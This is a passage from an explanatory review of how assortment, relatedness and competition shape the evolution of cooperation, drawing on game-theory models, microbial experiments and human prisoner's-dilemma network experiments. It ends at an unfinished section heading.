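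In 1982 Ilan Eshel and Luca Cavalli-Sforza studied a more general model, in which a fraction m of individuals meet their own type and the rest meet random members of the population. In this model r equals m at every p, so cooperation evolves when mb > c. Iyer and Killingback (2020), in *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Assortative Interactions*, show that this kind of sorting has the same effect as changing the game's payoffs. With r = 0.5, b = 3 and c = 1, the population evolves as if everyone met at random but a cooperator earned 2 from a cooperator and 0.5 from a free-rider, while a free-rider earned 1.5 from a cooperator and 0 from another free-rider. A cooperator therefore earns more than a free-rider would with either type of partner.

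When r is constant, cooperation can require a different level of assortment to invade than to be stable. Cooney, Allen and Veller (2015), in *Assortment and the evolution of cooperation in a Moran process*, explain that Eshel and Cavalli-Sforza found two thresholds for a broad class of games. Cooperation is the only stable outcome above the higher threshold, and free-riding is stable below the lower one. Both thresholds equal c/b in the donation game, but they differ in Axelrod's version of the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In that game, cooperators can invade when r exceeds one-third but are stable only when it exceeds one-half. If r is 0.4, the population settles at one-third cooperators.

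Even a stable type can disappear from a small population by luck. Cooney and colleagues compare a single cooperator's chance of taking over a population of free-riders with a single free-rider's chance of taking over a population of cooperators. For the donation game, their formula gives a ratio of

e^[s(N − 1)(rb − c)],

where N is the size of the population and s is the strength of selection. With N = 100, r = 0.5, b = 3 and c = 1, the cooperator is 1.6 times as likely to take over when s is 0.01, and 141 times as likely when s is 0.1. Cooney and colleagues suggest that the model could describe nests with one parent each, whose young interact partly with nestmates and partly with the rest of the population.

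### Assortment that changes with frequency

Partner choice tends to fail when either cooperators or free-riders are rare. In one of Bergstrom's models, everyone carries a label that is sometimes wrong. Everyone prefers partners labelled as cooperators, so individuals end up with partners with the same label. If nine labels in ten are right, r is 0.64 when half the population cooperates and 0.39 when either type makes up a tenth. It falls to zero as either type becomes very rare. When nearly everyone cooperates, most individuals labelled as free-riders are really cooperators with the wrong label, so a true free-rider still has plenty of cooperative partners.

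With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperators in this example die out if they start below 8% of the population, and otherwise settle at 92%. As with partner sampling, free-riders can always invade a population of cooperators. Better labels would reduce the number of free-riders but wouldn't eliminate them.

Group living can make r rise with p. *Rapid evolution of cooperation in group-living animals* (Franz, Schülke and Ostner, 2013) simulated 100 individuals in groups of up to ten. At each step, 2% of individuals moved to another group, and any group that grew too large split at random. When helping had no effect on survival or reproduction, r stayed about the same except when one type was very rare. When it did, r was higher at most frequencies but lower when cooperators were rare.

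Two processes produced this pattern. Groups with many cooperators grew and split faster, creating more groups of the same kind. But when cooperators were rare, most newcomers to their groups were free-riders, which then reproduced faster than the cooperators around them. Franz and colleagues suggest that such feedback might explain why species with similar population structures, such as humans and chimpanzees, cooperate to different degrees. The simulation shows this is possible but includes no data on either species.

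Even if their founders meet at random, long-lived groups can also make cooperation stable once it is common but unable to spread when it is rare. Bergstrom describes a 1976 model by Dan Cohen and Ilan Eshel in which groups grow for a time and then mix. If groups break up quickly, only weak altruism spreads, as in Hamilton's model. If groups last long enough, a population of cooperators and a population of free-riders are both stable. A free-rider that joins a group of cooperators does well at first, but its descendants take over the group, which then grows more slowly than all-cooperator groups.

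In Maynard Smith's haystack model, two mice start a group in each haystack. If either is aggressive, only aggressive mice remain by harvest. Suppose that two timid founders leave four times as many descendants as two aggressive ones. A mouse with a timid partner then leaves twice as many descendants if it is timid as it would if it were aggressive, but a timid mouse with an aggressive partner leaves none. Timid mice therefore spread if they start above one-third of the population and disappear if they start below it.

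### The edge of a cluster

A population-wide r also may not show what happens where cooperators and free-riders meet. Bergstrom and Oded Stark modelled farmers on a road around a lake, each of whom plays a prisoner's dilemma with two neighbours. Sons copy whoever earned the most among their father and his neighbours. With b = 3 and c = 1, the middle farmer in a string of three cooperators earns 4, the outer two earn 1, and the free-riders next to them earn 3. The outer cooperators' sons copy the middle farmer and keep cooperating. In a string of two cooperators, both earn 1 and their sons switch to free-riding.

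A lone free-rider among cooperators earns 6, so the sons of both its neighbours copy it. But the three free-riders that result can't spread further, because each cooperator at the new edge has a more successful cooperator on its other side. Free-riders can therefore invade the ring but can't take it over. In a later version of the model, Eshel, Larry Samuelson and Avner Shaked found that cooperators made up at least 60% of the ring in the long run if mutations were very rare.

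### Starting and lasting

Some cooperative strategies need assortment to get started but not to continue. In 1981 Axelrod and Hamilton, in *Evolution of cooperation*, examined this problem using the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and players that might meet repeatedly. If the chance of another round is always 0.9, each pair plays ten rounds on average, with these expected payoffs:

| Player | With a tit-for-tat partner | With a free-riding partner |
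|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 30 | 9 |
| Free-rider | 14 | 10 |

A lone tit-for-tat player among free-riders earns 9 while they earn 10, so it can't invade. Axelrod and Hamilton's solution was a small cluster of tit-for-tat players. If a fraction x of their interactions are with one another, they earn more than the surrounding free-riders when

30x + 9(1 − x) > 10.

This requires x to exceed 1/21, or about 5%. The calculation assumes that the cluster is a very small part of the population, so that free-riders outside it meet almost nobody but each other. With only one round, x would have to exceed one-third, as in the constant-r version of the same game. Repetition greatly reduces the clustering needed because a free-rider can exploit a tit-for-tat player only in the first round.

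Once tit for tat is common, it no longer needs clustering. Even if pairs form at random, a free-rider then earns 14, while tit-for-tat players earn 30. Free-riders in a cluster would do even worse, since they earn only 10 from each other. Clustering therefore helps tit for tat invade without helping free-riders return.

The chance of meeting again keeps free-riders out, but with these payoffs it must be at least two-thirds. If it is only 0.6, tit-for-tat players earn 7.5 from each other, but a player that alternates between free-riding and cooperating earns 7.8 from them. Axelrod and Hamilton point out that the chance of another meeting depends on lifespan, mobility and health. A change in any of these could undermine established cooperation without affecting how individuals cluster.

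Remembering only whether one was helped last time, and not by whom, is a weaker safeguard. Rankin and Taborsky (2009), in *Assortment and the Evolution of Generalized Reciprocity*, studied players that help their next partner, always a stranger, if their previous partner helped them. With random meetings, this strategy can't resist both free-riders and unconditional cooperators. With Axelrod and Hamilton's payoffs and a 50% chance of helping in the first round, it resists both only if assortment (r) is between 0.375 and 0.5. Free-riders can invade below that range, and unconditional cooperators can invade above it.

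Rewards can also make cooperation easier to maintain but harder to start. In the model from *Antisocial rewarding in structured populations* (dos Santos and Peña, 2017), cooperators and free-riders each contribute to a fund that rewards only their own type. An individual gets its reward if at least one other member of its group is of the same type, so members of the more common type are rewarded more often.

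The table applies their formulas to a public goods game in groups of five with b = 3 and c = 1. The relatedness values account for competition between neighbours, so they are lower than ordinary relatedness when that competition is strong.

| Net reward | Relatedness needed to invade | Relatedness needed to last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | None |

With no net reward, cooperation needs a relatedness of one-sixth both to spread when rare and to remain stable once established, as in the ordinary public goods game. With a net reward of 0.5, established cooperation is stable without relatedness, but rare cooperators need more than twice the earlier level to spread. Dos Santos and Peña conclude that spatial structure alone is not enough to stop free-riders from using rewards against cooperators.

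### Free-riders that copy the sorting trait

So far we have assumed that free-riders don't change how they sort, but a mutant free-rider might copy the trait that brings cooperators together, such as a marker or a preference for certain groups. Suppose that nearly everyone cooperates, with b = 3, c = 1 and r = 0.5. Cooperators get 2 each. An ordinary free-rider receives help from only half its partners and gets 1.5, so it can't invade. But a free-rider that copies the sorting trait perfectly receives help from all its partners and gets 3, so it can invade.

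Let r′ be the assortment that separates cooperators from these copying free-riders, and let k be what copying costs a free-rider beyond anything cooperators pay for the trait. Cooperation resists them if

r′b + k > c.

If copying is perfect, r′ is zero and k must exceed 1 in this example. If cooperators still detect some of the copies, so that r′ is 0.2, k must exceed 0.4. A trait that lowers everyone's fitness equally gives no protection by itself, because it must lower free-riders' fitness more than cooperators'.

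Some sorting traits barely help free-riders, even if they can copy them without losing fitness. For example, a free-rider whose offspring stay nearby surrounds its family with other free-riders. Founding small groups can have a similar effect, which helps explain how Powers and colleagues' small-group gene became associated with cooperation.

The payoffs from the earlier example of random pairs illustrate this. Each individual leaves 2 offspring, minus 1 if it cooperates, plus 4 times the share of its companions that cooperate. Suppose half the founders cooperate and groups last three generations before mixing. Founders with one version of a gene start groups of two, while those with the other version all join one very large group.

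| Founder | Descendants from a group of two | Descendants from the large group |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 63 | 20 |
| Free-rider | 22 | 51 |

A free-rider that copies the small-group habit leaves fewer than half as many descendants as one that doesn't. When the groups mix, 74% of carriers of the small-group gene cooperate, compared with 28% of carriers of the large-group gene. The small-group gene also spreads, because its carriers leave 42.5 descendants on average, while carriers of the large-group gene leave 35.2.

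This process favors small groups only if they last more than two generations, because after two generations the two versions of the gene leave equal numbers of descendants. When cooperators make up less than about 7% of the founders, free-riders leave more descendants even in groups of two, because two cooperators rarely start a group together. In sexual species, if the genes for group size and cooperation are on different chromosomes, random mating halves the association between them each generation, and selection has to rebuild it.

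### When a population can change its own sorting

People can also change how a whole population sorts, for example by changing the rules for forming teams. Nax and Rigos (2015), in *Assortativity evolving from social dilemmas*, model individuals who play a game in pairs and then vote to raise or lower r for everyone. Individuals tend to vote for more sorting if they did well with their own type or badly with the other type, and for less if they did badly with their own type or well with the other.

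For the donation game, the formulas reduce to two conditions. Sorting increases when more than half the population cooperates, and cooperation increases when r exceeds c/b. The first condition follows from how pairs vote. In a mixed pair, the cooperator votes for more sorting and the free-rider votes for less, so their votes cancel. The outcome then depends on pairs of cooperators, who tend to vote for more sorting, and pairs of free-riders, who tend to vote for less.

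With b = 3c, a population that starts with 60% cooperators and r = 0.4 ends with full cooperation and complete sorting. One that starts with 40% cooperators and r = 0.3 ends with neither. If only one starting value is above its threshold, the outcome depends on how far each is from its threshold and on whether r or behaviour changes faster.

Nax and Rigos found that the level of sorting, r, always ended at 0 or 1 in the games they studied. In Snowdrift games where mutual cooperation has a low payoff, the main supporters of more sorting are cooperators paired with free-riders. More sorting leaves fewer of these cooperators, so support for it falls. Nax and Rigos note that intermediate levels of sorting might survive if sorting were costly, but their model doesn't include such costs.

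Because everyone in this model shares the same r, a free-rider can't choose a different level. Other models let r vary between individuals. The debate about them began with Alger and Weibull's (2013) model, in which r is fixed but preferences evolve. Individuals care partly about their own payoff and partly about doing what would be best if everyone did the same. When preferences are private, r determines the stable balance between the two. Bergstrom had earlier described a similar rule, under which individuals act as if their partner would copy them with probability r. In the donation game, this rule leads to cooperation when rb > c.

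Jonathan Newton objected that this stability can vanish if assortativity evolves too. In the donation game, a mutant free-rider that also meets partners at random can invade a population of cooperators, however strongly they would sort among themselves. It meets cooperators and gets 3 while they get 2. Mutant cooperators that meet only each other can invade a population of free-riders, because they get 2 while everyone else gets 0.

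Newton assumes that a mutant can set its own level of sorting, whereas Nax and Rigos assume that it has almost no influence over that level. Many real partnerships fall between these two cases because they need the consent of both sides. Newton's argument is therefore strongest for traits that let a free-rider reach cooperators without their consent.

Learning can create another kind of link that evolution may weaken. *Non-vertical cultural transmission, assortment and the evolution of cooperation* (Cohen, Lewin-Epstein and colleagues, 2021) models individuals who meet at random. With probability α, each tries to copy the partner it has just played with, and otherwise it tries to copy a random member of the population. If both behaviours are equally easy to copy and each attempt succeeds half the time, cooperation takes over when αb > c. Learning from partners helps cooperation because a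 free-rider that receives help, and so leaves more offspring, may have become a cooperator by the time it reproduces.

If free-riding is easier to copy than cooperation, the two types can coexist. Cohen and colleagues found that selection then favours a lower α, so individuals become less likely to learn from the partners they play with. As this link between learning and play is lost, cooperation and average fitness decline.

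### What keeps free-riders out

For cooperation to last, sorting must keep recovering before too many free-riders take advantage of its absence, as it did in Franz and colleagues' groups once cooperators were common. In Joshi and colleagues' mobile groups, sorting repeatedly broke down, and cooperation rose and fell. Sorting can also weaken when everyone cooperates, because it then makes no difference to who receives help. Selection no longer maintains it, so even a small fitness disadvantage can remove it.

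Competition also has to extend over a wider range than help. Franz and colleagues ensured this by letting all 100 individuals compete equally, whichever group they lived in. If competition had been local, the benefit of having cooperative neighbours could have disappeared, as it does in Taylor's model, even if r had been high at every frequency.

Finally, free-riders must be unable to copy the sorting trait without a substantial loss of fitness, or must gain too little from copying it, as with the habit of founding small groups.

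## What have experiments with microbes shown?

Microbes suit experiments on assortment because researchers can control how many cells start each group, when the groups mix, and how many generations pass between mixings. They can also give cooperators and free-riders different colours, which makes them easy to count.

### Losing in every culture and gaining overall

Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler (2009), in *Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System*, built two strains of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. The cooperators constantly make a small molecule that passes through cell membranes and switches on a gene for resistance to an antibiotic. The free-riders have the same gene and respond to the molecule, but don't make it. The cooperators also make a green fluorescent protein, so a machine can count them.

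The researchers first checked that the molecule worked as a shared good. In the antibiotic, pure cultures of free-riders grew more slowly than pure cultures of cooperators. The free-riders grew faster when the researchers added either the molecule or liquid in which cooperators had grown.

In the main experiment, Chuang and colleagues prepared cultures with 12 shares of cooperators, from none to 100%. After a period without the antibiotic, they diluted each culture a hundredfold into fresh liquid containing it and waited 12 to 13 hours. Over 21 trials, free-riders outgrew cooperators in the mixed cultures, though the difference was close to zero where cooperators were so rare that hardly anything grew. But cultures that started with more cooperators ended up larger, with a correlation of 0.988. When the researchers pooled equal volumes of the ten mixed cultures, the cooperators' overall share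 had risen by an average of 10.5 percentage points, even though their share had tended to fall within each culture, which is an example of Simpson's paradox.

The researchers had set those proportions by hand, so they next asked whether chance could produce enough variation. They diluted a half-and-half mixture so strongly that each of 288 wells received only a few founding cells, let the cells grow, and pooled the wells. They tried averages from 2.4 to 200 founders per well, and cooperators gained overall when the average was small enough.

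If all occupied wells are equally full when the antibiotic phase begins, we can estimate the fraction of variation that lies between wells (F_ST) after each dilution by averaging one divided by the number of founders across those wells.

| Average founders per well | Variation between wells, F_ST |
|---|---|
| 2.4 | 0.51 |
| 4.8 | 0.27 |
| 9.6 | 0.12 |
| 19.2 | 0.06 |
| 200 | 0.005 |

Finally, Chuang and colleagues repeated the cycle, using each round's pooled cells to found the next round's wells. They started with 10% cooperators and kept the average at two to three founders per well. After five rounds, cooperators made up more than 95% of the population. Chance had a large effect in the first rounds. With 2.5 founders per well and 10% cooperators, only about seven of the 288 wells would contain cooperators alone, and the three plates of 96 wells differed most in the early rounds.

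Part of the cooperators' disadvantage may come from making the green protein, so the experiment doesn't isolate the disadvantage of making the shared molecule. The paradox also disappears if the cultures grow until they stop by themselves, because one that began with 20% cooperators then ends up about as large as one that began with 80%.

*Interactions mediated by a public good transiently increase cooperativity in growing Pseudomonas putida metapopulations* reports the same limit with a shared good that the bacteria make naturally. *Pseudomonas putida* releases pyoverdine, a molecule that captures iron from the surroundings. Groups with more cooperators grew faster at first, which raised the cooperators' overall share. As pyoverdine built up, adding more helped less, and it stopped helping once iron no longer limited growth. The rise was therefore temporary, much like the window for remixing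 in Cooper and Wallace's simulations.

### When the benefit does not rise in a straight line

In 2010 Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler tested Hamilton's rule in an engineered *E. coli* system. The benefit did not rise linearly with the number of cooperators, so the simple rule needed correcting.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a shared good benefits no one unless at least 60% of a group makes it, and is then worth 3 to every member. Half the population cooperates. In one arrangement, half the groups have 80% cooperators and half have 20%. In another, 18% of groups contain only cooperators, 18% contain only free-riders, and the rest are half cooperators and half free-riders. F_ST, which is also the self-counted r, is 0.36 in both.

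In the first arrangement, cooperators receive an average of 2.4 and free-riders 0.6, a difference of 1.8. In the second, cooperators receive 1.08 and free-riders nothing. If cooperating costs 1.5, cooperators become more common in the first population and less common in the second, even though r, the cost and the good are identical. Predicting the outcome therefore requires more detail about how the groups vary than r provides, and knowledge of how the benefit changes with the number of cooperators. The same problem arose earlier with synergy between pairs, and microbes often share goods that work better or worse as they accumulate.

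### Bottlenecks in bacteria that sense crowding

The cooperators in Chuang and colleagues' experiments made their molecule all the time. Many bacteria instead use quorum sensing. They release signal molecules and start making shared goods when enough of the signal has built up around them. Bruger (2016), in *Quorum Sensing and the Stabilization of Cooperative Behavior in Vibrio Bacteria*, tested whether small founding groups also favour cooperators that use quorum sensing.

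The experiments used *Vibrio harveyi*, a marine bacterium, and *Vibrio cholerae*, which causes cholera. Their only food was casein, a milk protein that the cells must break down outside their bodies with enzymes. Bruger compared three strains of each species:

- The wild type makes the enzymes when it senses crowding.
- An unconditional cooperator has a mutation that makes it behave as if it were always crowded.
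- A free-rider has a mutation that makes it behave as if it were always alone.

Bruger mixed one kind of cooperator with about nine times as many free-riders and divided them among the wells of a plate, aiming for one or two founders per well. After two or three days of growth, Bruger pooled the wells and repeated the cycle. Over seven cycles, both kinds of *V. harveyi* cooperator took over almost completely. In *V. cholerae*, the wild type rose from 10% to 80% and the unconditional cooperator from 10% to 95%. *V. cholerae* was a harder test because its free-riders start slowly on casein but recover much of their growth by the second day.

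When Bruger instead grew *V. harveyi* cooperators and free-riders together in still liquid, the free-riders eliminated the unconditional cooperators, whether the cooperators started at 1% or 99% of the population. The wild type and the free-riders could not invade each other. Adding a little agar to hinder movement made no difference. So leaving the cells undisturbed did not produce enough assortment, although dividing them into wells had.

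The wild-type *V. harveyi* result is not strictly an example of Simpson's paradox, though. Bruger had found that this strain does as well as free-riders in well-mixed cultures, because it doesn't use resources to make enzymes while there are too few cells to benefit. It therefore had no disadvantage to overcome inside the wells. The result for the unconditional cooperators is stronger evidence because they did have a disadvantage there.

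The wells were also an extreme kind of grouping. If they averaged 1.5 founders, 43% of occupied wells would have started from a single cell and so had no mixture. Bruger's experiments on soft agar, where cells can swim outwards, relied less on the experimenter. When cooperators and free-riders started mixed on the same spot, cooperators outcompeted free-riders at the edge of the spreading colony. However, spreading may also have disadvantages. *A fitness trade-off between local competition and dispersal in Vibrio cholerae biofilms* (2011) found that a single trait can create a trade-off between competing with neighbours and dispersing.

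A more recent experiment shows that bottlenecks may not favour all of a species' cooperative traits. The soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* hunts in groups, and when food runs out its cells gather into fruiting bodies, where some become spores. Kalathera, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), in *Bottleneck size drives the evolution of cooperative traits in an aggregative multicellular myxobacterium*, let populations evolve through repeated severe or mild bottlenecks while four cooperative traits were all under selection: growth, predation, forming spores in fruiting bodies, and germination. Severe bottlenecks favoured only growth and fruiting-body formation. So when a species has several cooperative traits, measuring one is not enough to tell whether small founding groups favour cooperation in general.

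### Free-riders that create their own bottlenecks

In all these experiments, the researchers made the populations small. Free-riders might shrink a population themselves if they use up a shared good that everyone needs to survive. *Defectors Can Create Conditions That Rescue Cooperation* (Waite, Cannistra and Shou, 2015) explored this possibility in a simulation based on microbial growth.

The simulation had 144 locations connected by migration. Each began with 100,000 individuals, half of them free-riders. Cooperators released a resource that both types needed, and free-riders reproduced faster at every resource level. All the locations started with the same mixture, so cooperators had no variation between locations to help them. In most runs, cooperators disappeared everywhere, the resource ran out, and the whole population went extinct after about 200 hours.

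Waite and colleagues found that free-riders could nevertheless rescue cooperation in three ways:

1. As a local population collapses, the last few free-riders sometimes die before the last few cooperators. The surviving cooperators can then grow again without competition from free-riders.
2. Extinction leaves empty locations. With the resource production used in most runs, a single cooperator placed in one had a 41% chance of founding a lasting population. A free-rider arriving alone had nothing to live on.
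3. Scarcity favours mutants that grow well on little of the resource. If these mutants are neither too rare nor too common at first, they can shrink local populations further, which increases the differences between locations.

Cooperators sometimes survived better when free-riders were present from the start than when free-riders appeared later by mutation, because early collapses had already created empty locations for cooperators to colonise. This kind of rescue worked at intermediate migration rates. Migrants have to reach empty locations for cooperation to spread, but they can also bring free-riders back to locations that had lost them.

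All this requires a shared good that free-riders can't live without. For example, *V. cholerae* free-riders that eventually grow on casein by themselves would be much less likely to cause a collapse. *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations* therefore used engineered *E. coli* that need a shared molecule to survive the antibiotic gentamicin. Combining theory with experiments, it concludes that feedback between population size and evolution can rescue cooperation.

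### Changing relatedness and competition separately

Chuang's team and Bruger each pooled all their wells before founding new ones, so a productive well could replace an unproductive one anywhere on the plate. Taylor's model predicts that cooperators would lose this advantage if extra offspring had to compete where they were born. In nature, high relatedness and local competition usually occur together, but in 2004 Ashleigh Griffin, Stuart West and Angus Buckling separated them in the laboratory.

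The researchers used *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that infects people with cystic fibrosis and, like *P. putida*, releases a molecule that captures iron. Cooperators form green colonies and free-riders form white ones. The researchers confirmed that free-riders outcompeted cooperators when iron was plentiful. They also confirmed that free-riders grew better with cooperators than without them when iron was scarce.

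Each population occupied 12 tubes and started with equal numbers of the two types. The researchers founded each tube from a single clone to make relatedness high, or from two clones to make it lower. They also varied how tubes contributed to the next round. Under global competition, they mixed the contents of all 12 tubes before choosing new founders, so fuller tubes supplied more founders. Under local competition, every tube supplied the same number.

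| | Fuller tubes supply more founders | Every tube supplies the same number |
|---|---|---|
| One clone per tube | Free-riders have nobody to exploit, and cooperators' tubes contribute more | Free-riders have nobody to exploit, but cooperators gain nothing from growing more |
| Two clones per tube | Free-riders exploit mixed tubes, but tubes with only cooperators contribute more | Free-riders exploit mixed tubes, and nothing makes up for it |

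The experiment ran for six rounds, or about 42 generations, with four populations in each treatment. Cooperators did better with higher relatedness and with global competition, and relatedness made less difference when competition was local. Together, these effects explained 94% of the variation in the cooperators' final share. Cooperators increased significantly only when high relatedness was combined with global competition. Free-riders increased in two of the other treatments, and one showed no significant change.

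This is the most direct evidence from microbes that high relatedness does not always make cooperation spread. The other bottleneck experiments were favourable to cooperators in this respect, because pooling the whole plate makes competition as global as possible.

### Partners that grow towards cooperators

So far cooperators have benefited from meeting their own kind. But when two species exchange different goods, clustering with one's own type isn't enough, because a cluster of free-riders could sit next to the other species and receive as much help as a cluster of cooperators. Momeni, Waite and Shou (2013) studied this problem in *Spatial self-organization favors heterotypic cooperation over cheating*, using three strains of baker's yeast that could not recognise each other.

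| Strain | Needs | Releases |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator (red) | Lysine | Adenine |
| Free-rider (cyan) | Lysine | Nothing |
| Partner (green) | Adenine | Lysine |

The strains can't breed with each other, so the partner acts as a second species. Without added nutrients, cooperators and free-riders both depend on the partner for lysine, but only cooperators give the partner adenine in return. When lysine is plentiful, free-riders grow about 2% faster than cooperators.

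Momeni and colleagues scattered equal numbers of the three strains at random on a gel, at 3,000 cells per square millimetre, and let them grow for six to eight generations. When they supplied both nutrients, the ratio of cooperators to free-riders fell below its starting value of one, as the free-riders' 2% advantage would suggest. Without the nutrients, the ratio rose above one.

The cells sorted themselves as they grew. A partner cell near a cooperator received adenine and divided, and its offspring filled the nearby space. They released more lysine, which helped the cooperator divide. A partner near a free-rider received little adenine and grew less. Cooperators therefore ended up with more partners around them than free-riders, although the starting positions were random. In this system, free-riders that contributed less were excluded more strongly. The process needed open space to grow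 into, as did several of the models in which limited dispersal favours cooperation.

Mixing the cells should remove this advantage, but in the first test cooperators took over in some mixed cultures and free-riders in others. Lysine was so scarce that a mutation for using it better could decide the outcome, whichever strain it arose in. Momeni and colleagues then took two cultures in which free-riders were increasing and grew them under different conditions. Free-riders kept gaining in well-mixed liquid and in gel that the researchers repeatedly disturbed, but cooperators gained when the cells stayed in place. Because free-riders started with an advantage in these cultures, the result supports the spatial explanation, though it comes from only two evolving cultures.

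The experiment fills a gap in Fletcher and Doebeli's argument that assortment doesn't require shared genes. In their thought experiment with bacteria, an experimenter had to pair up the cooperators. In this experiment, assortment arose from cooperators' effects on their partners' growth, without an experimenter pairing them or kinship between the two sides of the exchange.

### From laboratory plates to natural populations

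Engineered strains make it easier to identify what causes an outcome. Chuang and colleagues chose them partly because evolution may have given natural cooperators genetic safeguards against free-riders, which would make the effects of population structure hard to measure. For the same reason, engineered strains can't show how much natural cooperators depend on structure.

Longer experiments suggest that other kinds of protection can evolve quickly. Raj and Saini (2024), in *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation*, grew two yeast strains together for about 200 generations. The cooperators break down sucrose outside the cell, releasing sugars that free-riders can also eat. Cooperators became more common, and in every parallel line they had duplicated stretches of DNA that probably let them keep more of the sugar. In terms of the public goods game, cooperators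 got back a larger part of the benefit they produced, so they needed less assortment.

Regulating when to cooperate can also protect cooperators. Bruger let *V. harveyi* evolve on casein for 2,000 generations. New free-riders arose and took over nearly all the populations founded by unconditional cooperators, while those founded by the wild type, which regulates its cooperation, kept more cooperators. A strain that always cooperates, as many engineered strains do, may therefore be easier to exploit than its natural relatives.

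The imposed remixing is harder to compare with nature. Experiments show that a life cycle with two or three founders per group and complete pooling afterwards can favour cooperation, but few microbes are known to live that way. Lypaczewski, Chac and colleagues (2024), in *Vibrio cholerae O1 experiences mild bottlenecks through the gastrointestinal tract*, found that *V. cholerae* went through only mild bottlenecks inside the human body, and none in some patients, so one can't assume that wells founded by one or two cells resemble an infection. Severe bottlenecks could still occur elsewhere, such as when a few cells colonise a new surface in the sea.

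In *Siderophore cheating and cheating resistance shape competition for iron*, Butaitė, Baumgartner and colleagues (2017) found free-riders that made little or no pyoverdine living alongside cooperators in many natural soil and pond communities. The free-riders had genes for several receptors, which let them take up pyoverdine made by others. But cooperators made different types of pyoverdine, and a free-rider couldn't use a type without the matching receptor. This works like a marker, except that free-riders have to evolve a receptor instead of copying a signal. Butaitė and colleagues suggest that this could lead to an arms race. The two-strain experiments above couldn't have revealed this protection against free-riders, because their free-riders could always use the cooperators' product.

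Comparisons between species can test the predictions more widely. *Kin selection explains the evolution of cooperation in the gut microbiota* (Simonet and McNally, 2021) found that relatedness predicts how many genes for cooperation a species carries, across the full diversity of microbes in the human gut. This makes it less likely that the link between relatedness and cooperation is limited to a few laboratory strains. The finding is still a correlation, and a species' way of life could influence both its relatedness and the value of cooperating. Griffin and colleagues could rule out that explanation because they set relatedness themselves, but they tested only one trait in one species.

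## Do people on networks behave as the models assume?

While a bacterium built as a free-rider stays one, as do its descendants unless they mutate, people can cooperate in one round of a game and free-ride in the next. Most network models instead assume that individuals keep their type until they copy a neighbour, and that they are more likely to copy neighbours who earn more. Experimenters have tested these assumptions by linking volunteers through computers and paying them according to their scores.

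### Fixed grids and unequal networks

Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, followed Nowak and May's model as closely as they could. They placed 169 students in Madrid on a virtual 13-by-13 grid whose opposite edges were joined. Each player had eight neighbours and chose each round whether to cooperate or free-ride with all eight. Two cooperators earned 7 cents each, a free-rider earned 10 cents from a cooperator, and all other payoffs were zero. After each round, players saw what their neighbours had done and earned.

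In Nowak and May's terms, T was 10/7, or about 1.43, which is low enough for clusters of cooperators to grow under their copying rule. When Grujić and colleagues simulated that rule on a grid of this size, cooperators ended up either nearly everywhere or nowhere, depending on the starting pattern. Among the students, however, cooperation started above 50% and fell for about 25 rounds before levelling off at around 20%. It also stayed near 20% in a second part, when the computer reshuffled everyone's position after each round. In a third part, with fixed positions again, it started at 32% and fell to a similar level.

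Cooperators mostly did not cluster. In the first part of the experiment, only three players cooperated nearly all the time, and none of them were neighbours. In the third part, nine players did, and on average they had 1.33 neighbours who also cooperated nearly all the time, compared with the 0.39 expected by chance. The models predict a difference in this direction, but Grujić and colleagues caution against treating nine people as evidence of clustering.

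Two years later, Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues ran a much larger experiment with the same payoffs, reported in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012). They put 625 people on a grid with four neighbours each, and 604 on a network where people had between two and 16. Cooperation fell from about 60% to about 30% on both networks, along almost identical curves, although many simulations had suggested that hubs (people with many neighbours) would help cooperators. Hubs didn't clearly cooperate more or less than others, but there were too few of them to say much.

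The same people also played with neighbours who changed every round. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026), which compares these people with language models, reports average cooperation of 37% on the fixed grid and 29% with changing neighbours, and 41% and 32% on the unequal network. So the shape of the network made little difference, but keeping the same neighbours may have helped a little. Part of that gap could come from experience, because the same people played both versions in sequence.

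### Responding to neighbours instead of copying them

In Grujić and colleagues' experiment, more than 70% of choices matched what the best earner nearby had just done. This is weak evidence of copying, because with only two actions to choose from, many matches happen by chance. Matches were about as common when the researchers randomly rearranged the players on the grid, keeping each player's sequence of choices. In the questionnaire afterwards, no player reported copying the best earner. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues likewise found that the differences in earnings players saw on their screens did not predict their next choices.

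People's own last move and their neighbours' last moves together predicted whether they would cooperate. Those who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if more of their neighbours had cooperated, but those who had just free-ridden seldom cooperated, however many of their neighbours had. Grujić and colleagues call this "moody" conditional cooperation. In the third part of their experiment, 91 of the 169 players behaved this way, while 69 nearly always free-rode.

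A calculation with made-up but plausible numbers shows why this behaviour leads to a low, steady level of cooperation. Suppose a share f of the population cooperates. Someone who has just cooperated does so again with probability 0.4 + 0.4f, and someone who has just free-ridden cooperates with probability 0.2. If everyone's neighbours are a typical sample of the population, the share in the next round is

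f(0.4 + 0.4f) + 0.2(1 − f).

In a calculation that uses neither earnings nor the number of neighbours, cooperation starts at 60%, falls to 46%, 38% and 33% over the next three rounds, and settles at 29%. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) modelled a mixture of steady cooperators, steady free-riders and moody conditional cooperators, and found the same level of cooperation on very different networks as in a well-mixed population.

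Conditional cooperation also weakens clusters. In Nowak and May's model, a cooperator at the edge of a cluster keeps cooperating because it copies a successful cooperator further inside. A conditional cooperator in the same position may stop cooperating because some of its neighbours are free-riders, which leaves the next cooperator inward with a neighbour who doesn't cooperate.

*Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) interprets the large experiment differently, as a balance between self-interest and a wish to do what others do. The two accounts are hard to distinguish using the overall decline in cooperation, since in both, people respond to their neighbours' behaviour. The broader result also holds in smaller groups. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, analysed the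 decisions of 400 people in 25 separate groups, some on fixed grids and some reshuffled, and also concluded that the way people changed their behaviour did not promote cooperation.

### A ring where cooperation lasted

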